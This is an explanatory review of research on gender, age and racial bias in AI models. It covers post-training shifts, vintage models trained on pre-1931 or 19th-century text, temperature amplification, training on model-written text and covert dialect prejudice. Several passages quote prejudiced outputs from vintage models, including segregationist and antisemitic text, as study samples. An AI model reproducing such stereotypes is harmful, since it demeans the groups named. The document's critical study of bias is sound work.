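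Studies of written text find that post-training has a much larger effect. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared how often words for women and men appeared with 220 occupations in the Dolma corpus and in over 3 million texts by the first OLMo 7B models. In the corpus, only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with words for women than with words for men. Before post-training, the model's texts correlated strongly with these proportions but under-represented women even further. The fully post-trained version over-represented women in most occupations, although traditionally male jobs still had comparatively few women.

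Nobody could have predicted that reversal by counting words in the post-training data, because the instruction examples still favoured men in sentences about occupations, by 61% to 39%. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the comparisons between answers may have contributed, since the preferred answers were less skewed towards men than the rejected ones, but they didn't alter the data to test this. They also had to give the earlier model unfinished statements and the later ones questions, which could account for some of the difference.

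Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, through each stage of post-training. They asked for stories about people in 15 occupations without specifying their sex, and used another model to classify the main character in each of 9,600 stories. Compared with the model before post-training, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after training on sample answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times as high after training with automatically checked rewards. If half the characters in an occupation had been women at first, the last increase would raise their share to about 76%. The uncertainty ranges for the three stages overlap, so the main change came with the first stage.

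The shift would again have been hard to predict from the instruction data. Words for women were 7.7% more common in it than words for men, too small a difference to explain the shift, and its mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men. The results before post-training had changed too. At that stage, OLMo 3 already over-represented women, relative to American employment figures, in nearly all of the 84 occupations in a preliminary check, whereas the first OLMo had under-represented them. The two studies used different prompts, so the change may not be entirely due to the models.

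The ranking of the jobs still followed the old pattern. Secretaries and nurses were the most likely to be women, and mechanics and carpenters the least. Someone using corpus counts would have predicted that order fairly well but badly underestimated how many of the characters were women.

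## Models trained only on text from one period

The pronoun experiment with Pythia changed only part of the training text. Developers of vintage models go further and use no text published after a chosen year. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one is close to a natural experiment on how the era of the training text affects a model.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the model best suited to this, talkie-1930. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. The developers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on web pages from FineWeb. They offer the twin on their download page, talkie-lm, for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models.

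Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with its twin on language understanding, arithmetic and general knowledge. Talkie did worse overall, though the gap roughly halved once they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. No published study appears to have compared the two models on bias. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, September 2026) still listed a comparison with the twin as future work.

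Such a comparison would be worth running, but it wouldn't completely isolate the effect of the era. Web pages differ from old print in genre, authorship and number of scanning errors, any of which could cause a difference in bias. A cleaner design would use the same kind of source and vary only the cutoff year. Luo and colleagues mention one family of models that might suit this, Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

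### What vintage models write about social groups

Polay and colleagues asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. The answer was that it would not, because "Black and white should be kept separate". Another answer described women as intellectually inferior to men. One would expect such answers from a model trained on text from that period, but these examples were hand-picked, so they can't show how often talkie produces them.

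Yakura and colleagues tested this more systematically by turning 12 questions from old opinion surveys into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a job when her husband can support the household. They collected at least 25 answers to each. Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on 10 of the 12. For example, the answer they used for talkie on interracial marriage was that it is "unsuccessful", since "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

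The models differ less in general than 10 out of 12 suggests, because the researchers chose contested topics and took four of the questions from a list ranked by how much public opinion had changed since the 1970s. GPT-5.5 is also a much more capable model with different post-training. It declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers had to make it choose.

Yakura and colleagues could check eight of talkie's positions against old Gallup polls, and five matched the majority view. Coin tosses would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some mismatches may reflect changes in opinion after talkie's cutoff, and others may reflect disagreement between the public and the people who wrote for print. Talkie's answers are therefore weak evidence of what people believed in 1930, although they may still show what a model learns from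 the print of that time.

There is less evidence about other vintage models. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913. They warn that it may produce offensive text but did not measure how it describes any group. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper on a vintage model of Classical Chinese, includes a similar warning about gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy.

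*TimeCapsule* (2026) reports word associations from a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. In that model, "progress" is close to "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", while in a modern version of BERT it is close to "improvement", "invention" and "machine". The two models differ in more than the date of their text, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a bias test built around the names of social groups would miss this kind of association, because "progress" doesn't name a group.

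### A loaded prompt and neutral prompts

The only published figure for how often models trained on text from one period produce prejudiced text comes from Polish models. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled about 3.1 billion words of Polish published from 1800 to 1918, mostly in periodicals, and trained three small models on them. The largest has 349 million parameters.

Kocur first gave the two larger models a loaded prompt, the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model continued with an antisemitic stereotype, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The largest model wrote in the style of a population report, with invented numbers. It put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at 700,000 and, three lines later, the number of all Jews in the province at 82,000. This second passage is less openly hostile, but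 a reader could more easily mistake it for fact.

Kocur then gave the largest model prompts from documents that mention no national, ethnic or religious group. Of the 2,577 continuations, 320 (12.42%) mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

If the other 288 were similar, about 1.2% of the neutral continuations would contain prejudice. Because only 32 were read, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%. Someone who saw only the tavern-keeper passage would badly overestimate how often a user gets such text without seeking it. But even at 1%, a model with a large audience would produce many prejudiced passages.

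The count covers only nationality, ethnicity and religion, so it misses contempt for women or poor people. It also depends heavily on the judge, so two studies could report very different rates for the same text. Kocur gave five modern language models the same written definition of prejudice and 301 continuations that mentioned a group. The strictest model judged 39.9% of them prejudiced and the most lenient 6.3%.

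Kocur compared the vintage models with modern Polish ones on vocabulary and spelling but not on prejudice, and did not measure how often the original newspapers were prejudiced. The 1.2% figure therefore can't show whether the old text made the model more prejudiced than a modern one, or whether the model repeats its sources accurately.

### Bestsellers from seven decades

Fine-tuning an existing model on old books is cheaper than training a new one. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues, 2025) used 593 novels, mostly bestsellers, from 1950 to 2019 to fine-tune a separate version of each of three modern models for every decade. Each version completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" 50 times per sentence, and GPT-4 classified the answers.

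These are some of the results for Llama 3 70B:

| Decade of the novels | CEO is a man | CEO is a woman | Mathematician is Black | Person defacing a monument is Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 60% | 8% | 28% | 22% |
| 1960s | 50% | 4% | 26% | 34% |
| 1970s | 62% | 8% | 28% | 18% |
| 1980s | 62% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| 1990s | 36% | 12% | 28% | 26% |
| 2000s | 36% | 12% | 14% | 38% |
| 2010s | 42% | 22% | 6% | 48% |

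Many answers did not specify a group, so the figures for men and women don't add up to 100%.

Madhusudan and colleagues connect the increase in women to feminism and women's progress in business, and the rise in negative portrayals of Islam in the 2000s to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The overall changes are in the expected direction, but the evidence for when they happened is weak. With 50 answers per cell, the increase from 8% to 22% for women is a rise from 4 answers to 11. The rise for Islam from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s is a difference of six answers, and the figure had already been 36% for the 1980s. The increase from 22% to 48% over the whole period is harder to explain by chance.

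The 1950s novels never mention a "CEO", so that version of the model must have relied on what it had learned about chief executives in its original training, perhaps combined with how the novels portray men and women in general. Madhusudan and colleagues see this as an advantage over word embeddings, which can't score a word that is missing from the text. But the 60% and 8% are therefore not a measurement of the novels alone, and counting words near "CEO" in those books could not have predicted the result.

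The share of answers naming a Black mathematician fell from 28% to 6%, which does not fit a simple story of progress. Part of the fall occurred because the later versions mentioned race less often, with answers naming a Black, white or Asian mathematician falling from 50% to 24% of the total. But even among those answers, the Black share dropped from just over half to a quarter. Bestsellers of the 1950s seem unlikely to have contained many Black mathematicians, so the original training probably influenced this result as well.

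Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from the books, because the three models gave similar results after fine-tuning. For instance, women made up between 69% and 73% of the nurses in all three, averaged over the decades. But models from different companies learn from much of the same web text, which could explain the similarity. The differences between decades are better evidence, since each model started from the same point for each decade and only the novels changed.

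### Can a model represent the past?

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested whether researchers need a model trained only on period text. They had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o mini on similar passages, and trained a small model, GPT-1914, only on books from 1880 to 1914. A classifier then estimated when each continuation was written. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose, even when the prompt included 20 examples of the old style. Continuations from GPT-1914 and the fine-tuned model had nearly the same spread of estimated dates as the real books.

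Expert readers noticed more than the classifier did. Underwood and colleagues showed them a real passage alongside three written by models and asked which was real. They picked the real one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's passage 30% of the time. Judging a single passage was harder, especially for attitudes. The researchers asked, "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Nobody alive can answer that from experience, so it is hard to establish whether a vintage model is more or less prejudiced than its period.

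*Chronologic*, a benchmark that Underwood, Qiu and colleagues published in September 2026, partly avoids this problem by using real historical passages as the correct answers. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as a history published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. The scores depend greatly on how the researchers test the models.

In one version of the test, Talkie gave the real answer a higher probability than the false ones on 39.5% of the fill-in-the-gap questions, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. This is a rare controlled comparison of the pair, but it measures how well they fit the period, not how they treat social groups.

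In the other version, the models wrote their own answers. On open-ended writing, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, while a real period passage would average about 90 points. Talkie is a much weaker model and had trouble following the instructions. But even the best modern models tended to caricature the past, for example by sometimes making women in nineteenth-century dialogue exaggeratedly pious.

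A modern chatbot imitating a Victorian may show how people now imagine Victorians rather than the biases Victorians had. Anyone who wants to know what associations a model picks up from old text would do better to measure the probabilities assigned by a model trained only on such text.

### Later text, scanning errors and modern judges

Vintage models still contain some traces of later periods. An early version of talkie could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Kocur removed 3,733 documents from the Polish collection, most because they showed signs of later text, and estimates that 0.04% to 0.38% of what remains is still too recent, including modern translations of old works. A translator could soften an insult without using any noticeably modern words, so a search for modern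 vocabulary wouldn't find the change.

Scanning errors are a bigger problem for text quality. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Kocur tried to correct 20 short passages by hand and had to give up on nine, some of which mixed lines from two newspaper columns. Mixed columns put words from unrelated articles next to each other, which could weaken real associations with a group or create false ones in a model that learns from which words occur together.

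Post-training introduces modern influence more directly. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on sample answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and similar books. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate how well talkie followed instructions, and trained talkie further on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this post-training makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After this process, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a web article. The modern ratings could also have made talkie's answers about race or sex milder, but nobody has measured whether they did. Testing the version from before post-training avoids this problem.

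Luo and colleagues used a stricter method for TypewriterLM. Apart from common function words, every word in a sample answer had to come from the passage of pre-1913 text it was based on. This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern preferences can still influence the examples, because a language model helped select them and Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand.

### The dispute over guardrails

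Levine and colleagues released their model, talkie, with a two-sentence warning that its output reflects the values of its sources and can be offensive. Polay and colleagues say the developers rejected post-training guardrails as a "thumb on the scale", but argue that choosing the corpus had already influenced the model's output. After the release, the developers added a filter to the chat website that hides flagged answers behind a "Show it anyway" button. The downloadable model has no such filter.

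The case against guardrails is strongest for research. *TimeCapsule* argues that a Victorian model without racist and imperial assumptions would be useless for studying how those ideas formed. Kocur also refuses to suppress prejudiced output in the model itself, but distinguishes between giving researchers documented models and offering the public a chatbot. Kocur released the Polish models with a content warning and terms of use, and advises against any public chatbot without a filter and a visible explanation of what it is. Luo and colleagues say their future releases will include warnings and guardrails.

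Using a website filter as the guardrail resolves much of the disagreement, because the underlying model stays unchanged and researchers can still study its prejudices. Post-training the model to avoid them would alter the evidence, so the "thumb on the scale" objection is reasonable mainly against post-training.

However, a filter doesn't address the historians' complaint about casual users. When an answer is hidden, these users learn only that it may be offensive, and a polite answer passes the filter with no warning about whose view it is.

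## Do outputs match the record or exaggerate it?

Researchers need a measured baseline to show that a model exaggerates the record, and Kocur had none for the Polish newspapers. Most researchers use the model's training text, present-day population figures, or a distribution that people judge to be fair.

Whether a model appears to exaggerate a bias can depend on what its outputs are compared with. Suppose women hold 40% of the posts in an occupation, but only 25% of the training texts about it describe women, and the developer wants stories about it to be split evenly between women and men. A model that writes about women 25% of the time matches its training text, but falls 15 points short of the workforce and 25 points short of the developer's aim. The claim that this model "only reflects reality" is therefore true only if "reality" means the training text.

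*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) examined 1,344 images from three image generators and counted any departure from an equal distribution as bias. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that almost every model is biased by that standard, because an unbiased one would have to show equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. Fairness judgements don't always favour equality either. In-Mind describes a system for recommending college subjects whose users preferred a gender-biased version to a balanced one.

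### The accuracy defence

The case for leaving an accurate output alone is strongest when a request has a factual answer. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of female popes and Black Vikings, which In-Mind attributes to an attempt to promote diverse outputs. The images of popes were misleading for anyone who wanted to know what popes had looked like.

Choosing a target to replace the population figures is also hard. An even split between men and women is clear, but race has no obvious equivalent, and equal shares for a few broad racial groups may not match any country's population. A developer who departs from the figures has to impose another target on users who had no say in it. Some psychologists also argue that stereotypes spread because they capture something observable. For jobs, the close match between embedding scores and women's share of each occupation supports this view.

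But this defence works only if the output matches the population, and it covers only the overall proportions. If 70% of the people in a job are men, a model that portrays all of them as men is inaccurate, even though it gets the majority right. The figures also have to come from the right country. In-Mind warns that models trained largely on American data may treat American patterns as a global default.

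### How generation alone can amplify

A model can learn the record perfectly and still exaggerate it, because its output also depends on how each word is chosen from the model's probabilities. Suppose 70% of the texts about a job use "he" and 30% use "she", and the model has learned those probabilities exactly. Plain sampling picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, so about 70% of the model's texts will use "he".

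Most systems also have a setting called temperature, *T*, which changes the probabilities before the program picks a word. It raises each one to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q(\text{he}) = \frac{p(\text{he})^{1/T}}{p(\text{he})^{1/T} + p(\text{she})^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring the probabilities. The squares are 0.49 and 0.09, so "he" gets 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. At a temperature of 0.7, it gets 77%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely word, so it writes "he" every time. Temperatures above 1 lower the share of "he", which falls to 60% at a temperature of 2.

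The training text and the model are the same in every case, so someone who counted the pronouns in the corpus would correctly predict the direction of the skew but could misjudge its size by 30 points. A user who reads a single story can't see the difference, because a story about one person usually contains only one of the two pronouns.

### Image generators and their captions

Early studies found that image models amplified bias even relative to their training data. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues reported this in programs that predict several labels at once, including a person's gender. The result is puzzling if training rewards a close fit to the data.

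Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated this puzzle in Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on captioned pictures from the web. They generated 500 images for each of 62 occupations with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They then compared women's share of these images (*G*) with their share of the training images for the same occupation (*D*), both as percentages:

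$$\text{amplification} = |G - 50| - |D - 50|$$

In one example, women appear in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

Much of this difference came from comparing prompts with captions that were worded differently. The prompts never mentioned gender, but about 60% of the training captions did, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions specified gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Training images of mechanics whose captions left out gender were therefore more likely to show men than images of mechanics overall. Among training images of engineers whose captions left out gender, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images.

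The average fell as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison closer:

| Training captions compared with the prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |
| The same captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

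The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, the amplification was 2.05 points. One of the four prompts, "A portrait photo of", still showed 8.72 points after the researchers applied both conditions, so mismatched captions don't explain all of the amplification.

Users still see few female engineers when they type short prompts, but this is because the model has mostly learned accurately what people leave unsaid. People's habit of leaving things unsaid could also mislead anyone who counts words in text, since "female mechanic" adds to the count for women even though it suggests that a plain "mechanic" is a man. A forecaster should count the passages that resemble the expected request.

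Later work still reports amplification. According to TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025), the direction and strength of the distortion depend on the language of the prompt, so an English baseline may be a poor guide to German or Chinese ones.

### Younger women, older men

Population figures are a more reliable baseline for age than for most stereotyped traits. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found no clear difference between the ages of men and women in the American workforce since 2009. They also found that occupations with more women didn't have younger workers.

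In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, however, women were consistently younger than men. On the film database IMDb, where the researchers could check celebrities' real ages, the gap was 6.5 years. In service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year the study examined, but Google Images showed them as younger. Nine language models also linked women with youth. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, social categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87).

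In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. Each prompt gave a man's or a woman's name, and the two sets of names were matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in the résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience. The age gap was a similar 1.3 years when ChatGPT generated the names itself.

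The age gap in the outputs can't be defended as accurate, because the workforce as a whole has no such gap between women and men. The census doesn't give ages by sex within each occupation, so some of the 54 occupations could have a gap, but a general one is unlikely.

We don't know whether ChatGPT exaggerated the age gap in its training text. OpenAI has not published that text, and a correlation in GPT-2 can't be converted into years on a résumé. ChatGPT could have matched the gap or even reduced it. Guilbeault and colleagues describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias, which is fair in the sense that it could spread the bias further.

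The researchers also asked ChatGPT to score the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants scored higher, and each additional year of age raised a man's score by about 0.04 points more than a woman's. Over a 30-year age difference, that adds up to 1.2 points, which is small but could matter if an employer interviews only the top few. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

A test that only counted men and women would miss this bias, because the résumés could be split evenly between them and still present the women as younger. In Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*, Guilbeault similarly criticizes the filters companies use to block stereotyped material.

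### The missing female animals

There are no real-world statistics to compare with stories about talking animals, so in *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) compared models with people who did almost the same task. They gave six models the opening of a story in which an animal says that it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. Using seven animals, four destinations and several sampling temperatures, they collected 23,800 stories. The human baseline came from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who completed the version in which the animal goes to a river.

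| Stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Models, all four settings | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character, but that figure compares people's river stories with the models' stories in all four settings. For the river alone, the difference is nearly fivefold. In that setting, male animals made up a smaller share of all characters in the models' stories than in people's, but a much larger share of the characters with a gender. Whether the models exaggerated the male bias therefore depends on whether the measure includes characters without a gender.

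Published books are another possible baseline. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) cites an analysis of 300 popular children's books in which male animals appeared twice as often as female ones, which would make a third of the gendered animals female. Finkley and colleagues also cite research showing that girls and women became more common in children's books over the twentieth century while female animals did not. Someone who knew this history would have predicted more male animals than female ones, but not that GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and the other models would leave female animals out almost entirely.

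Low temperature can't explain the result, because the proportions barely changed at higher or lower temperatures. One would expect this if a model is already almost certain which pronoun to use for a given animal. For example, GPT-5.1 used neutral pronouns for 99.3% of birds.

The researchers suspect that developers trained their models to use neutral wording to avoid gender bias. They couldn't test this because most of the models are proprietary and, as Walsh told the University of Washington (2026), "we can only poke at them from the outside". But one of the six models was OLMo 3 7B, whose earlier versions are public, so someone could run the same prompt on a version from before post-training. Neutral wording alone wouldn't explain why the share of female animals fell more than the share of male ones.

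The OLMo 3 result also shows that the direction of a bias can depend on the request. In stories about people at work, Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3 over-represented women in most occupations. In the animal stories, only 3.2% of its characters were female, compared with 11.5% male. The direction also varies among occupations. Spillner, in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, found that ChatGPT made almost everyone in jobs associated with women female, well beyond what human biases would suggest. It followed the stereotype for manual workers, who were male, but made doctors female.

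No census records personality traits either. Wölfle and Schmuck (2026) compared how warm and competent ChatGPT models and people made men and women seem in ratings, stories and images. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, the differences between men and women were larger in ChatGPT's output than in human content. This is evidence that ChatGPT exaggerates these differences relative to what people produce, but the human content may differ from the models' training data. Ratings alone could also miss part of the problem. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), models' ratings of these groups resembled those in a human survey, but the text the models wrote was more negative about bisexual and nonbinary people.

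### When AI text returns to the web

People now publish much of what models write, and later models learn from it. If each model exaggerates the patterns in the text it learned from, an old pattern could grow with each new generation of models. Something similar can happen when police use arrest records to decide where to patrol, and those patrols lead to more arrests in the same places.

The pronoun example shows how fast this could happen. At a temperature of 0.5, the first model raises the share of "he" from 70% to 84%. A second model trained only on the first one's output, and sampled at the same temperature, reaches 97%, and a third reaches 99.9%. But human text greatly slows the process. If nine-tenths of each new corpus is human writing that stays at 70%, the share in the whole corpus settles at about 72%. If half is human, it settles at about 83%. Plain sampling does not systematically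 raise or lower the share.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tried this with a real but very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, either by continuing the opening of a real one or by imitating three examples. Some runs kept training the latest model in each round, while others restarted from an earlier model, so that only the generated text carried over.

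After each round, the model had to choose between two professions for real biographies. The gap score below is zero if it recognises men's and women's professions equally well:

| Training method | Round 0 (human text) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued openings | 13.18 | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Same model, three examples | 13.18 | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 |
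| Restarted model, continued openings | 13.18 | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Restarted model, three examples | 13.18 | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

After every round of training on generated text, the gap was wider than before this training began, and it followed familiar stereotypes. For example, the results increasingly favoured women for nurses and men for professors. But the growth wasn't steady. In one run, the score fell by more than 3 points and then rose by more than 4 in consecutive rounds, so small differences in the table mean little. In another, the score ended almost where it began, and by then the model did no better than guessing on a general knowledge test.

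Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general ability declines. One of their reasons is that the model became better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence because they measured it on the text generated in each round, which may simply be easier to predict. The knowledge test is stronger evidence. When the same model continued openings, its test score barely changed in the first round (from 42.1 to 42.0), while the gap grew from 13.18 to 15.84.

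Experiments with images are less consistent. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced a growing share of the photographs in two datasets with images from Stable Diffusion and trained new models on the mixtures. Bias didn't increase consistently, and on some tasks it fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that flaws in the generated images, such as blurry faces, may have contributed, so better generators might give a different result. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) also found that the change in bias depends on the dataset, the model's design and the generator's quality, though its tests used material such as coloured digits, not pictures of social groups.

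AI could also strengthen a stereotype by rewriting what people wrote. In a transmission chain, each participant retells the previous participant's version of a story. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* reports that ChatGPT-3 favoured details that fit gender stereotypes. Human participants do the same, so AI would strengthen the stereotype mainly by adding more retellings.

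The human-written part of the next training corpus may also change if AI images affect people's beliefs the way image search results seem to. Guilbeault and colleagues had 459 Americans search Google for pictures, either of occupations or of unrelated things such as apples, and then estimate the average age of people in various occupations. Participants who searched for unrelated things estimated that people in occupations they thought of as female were 2.15 years younger than people in those they thought of as male. Among participants who searched for occupations, the gap in estimates between those who picked a picture of a woman and those who picked a picture of a man was 0.84 years wider. They chose the pictures themselves, so some of the extra gap may reflect what they already believed.

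Training on model-written text would reinforce whatever models currently write, which isn't always the old pattern. If stories like the ones ChatGPT and OLMo 3 produced make up much of a future corpus, later models could learn that doctors are usually women and that a talking bear is "he" or "it".

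## What chat models say when a group is named and when it is only implied

A user can tell a chatbot that someone is Black, or paste in a message the person wrote in African American English. Researchers call a test overt if it names the social group, and covert if it only implies the group, for instance through dialect or a first name. The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model. A developer who checks only what a model writes about "Black people" may therefore wrongly conclude that training has removed an old stereotype.

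### One message in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) established this gap in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They borrowed the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge what the speakers are like. In such experiments, American listeners attach racial stereotypes to speakers of African American English even without being told the speakers' race.

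Hofmann and colleagues replaced the recordings with 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standardized American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into an unfinished sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be". Then they recorded the probability that the model gave to each adjective from the Princeton surveys, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race. The score for an adjective *x* is an average over the *n* pairs:

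$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{dialect version}_i)}{P(x \mid \text{standard version}_i)}$$

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more strongly with the dialect than with standard English. Suppose a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version and 0.1% after the standard one. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.69, so this pair raises the score for "lazy", although the model would rarely write the word in either case.

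People who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, so the researchers ran a second version with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. The results were similar, and the main figures combine both versions.

### A match with 1933

The researchers tested 12 models, all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the most common answers in the 1933 and 1951 surveys. The survey answers also included some praise, such as "musical" and "loyal", but the models added more insults, such as "dirty" and "rude".

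Hofmann and colleagues then measured how highly each model ranked the adjectives that people had chosen in each survey. Agreement was strongest for 1933, fell with each later survey, and was close to chance for 2012. They left out GPT-4 because OpenAI's interface didn't supply all the probabilities. When the prompts named Black and white people instead, the trend reversed and the answers were closest to those of 2012. But these answers almost never agreed with any survey more than chance would predict, so they aren't good evidence that the models had adopted the views of 2012.

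The match with 1933 doesn't show that the prejudice came from text written in the 1930s. The 1933 answers were the most negative of any survey, so a model that linked the dialect only with insults would tend to match them best, whatever the age of its sources. Hofmann and colleagues say one likely source is web pages that mock the dialect. That fits the audit of the web corpus C4, in which native speakers judged that many texts with features of the dialect were not written by native speakers.

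There is also no fully comparable present-day figure for people, because the surveys asked about African Americans by name, not about speakers of a dialect. People today might still judge the dialect harshly. In one experiment, listeners thought a Black speaker more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in African American English. Modern prejudice of this kind could be enough to produce the models' answers.

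Still, the tone of the books about Black Americans barely changed, and the models' answers when the group is only implied look more like those books than like the later surveys. This supports using books to forecast bias in models.

### Jobs, verdicts and other explanations

Hofmann and colleagues repeated the procedure with 84 occupations in place of adjectives. The models linked the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Jobs with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, although the strength of the link accounted for only about 19% of the variation in prestige.

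In another test, the models had to decide a hypothetical trial in which the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. They chose conviction for 68.7% of the dialect tweets and 62.1% of the standard ones. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect tweets and 22.8% of the standard ones.

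To get these verdicts, the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "convicted" and "acquitted", corrected for how likely each word was without the tweet, and counted the higher one as the decision. They did not ask the models to write verdicts, partly because that would have meant getting around some models' safeguards. The percentages therefore reflect these relative probabilities, and a deployed chatbot might have refused to answer. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks are artificial.

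Hofmann and colleagues also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors, and concluded that neither a general prejudice against dialects nor one against non-standard text could adequately explain the results. They then tested eight features of African American English separately, including "finna" for something about to happen and "ain't" as a general negative. Each feature evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

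### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was, to see how post-training affects answers when a group is named and when it is only implied. In this table, strength is the average score of the 1933 stereotypes minus that of the other adjectives. Favourability is measured for the five leading adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

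| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Before training with human feedback, the stereotypes were about equally strong whether the prompt named the group or only implied it. After training, they had disappeared from answers to prompts that named the group, but the small changes in answers to prompts that only implied it were within the range of chance.

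A covert prejudice score of 0.187 is also a modest effect on any single word. If the logarithms are natural, using the dialect raised the probability of the 1933 adjectives by about 20% relative to the other adjectives.

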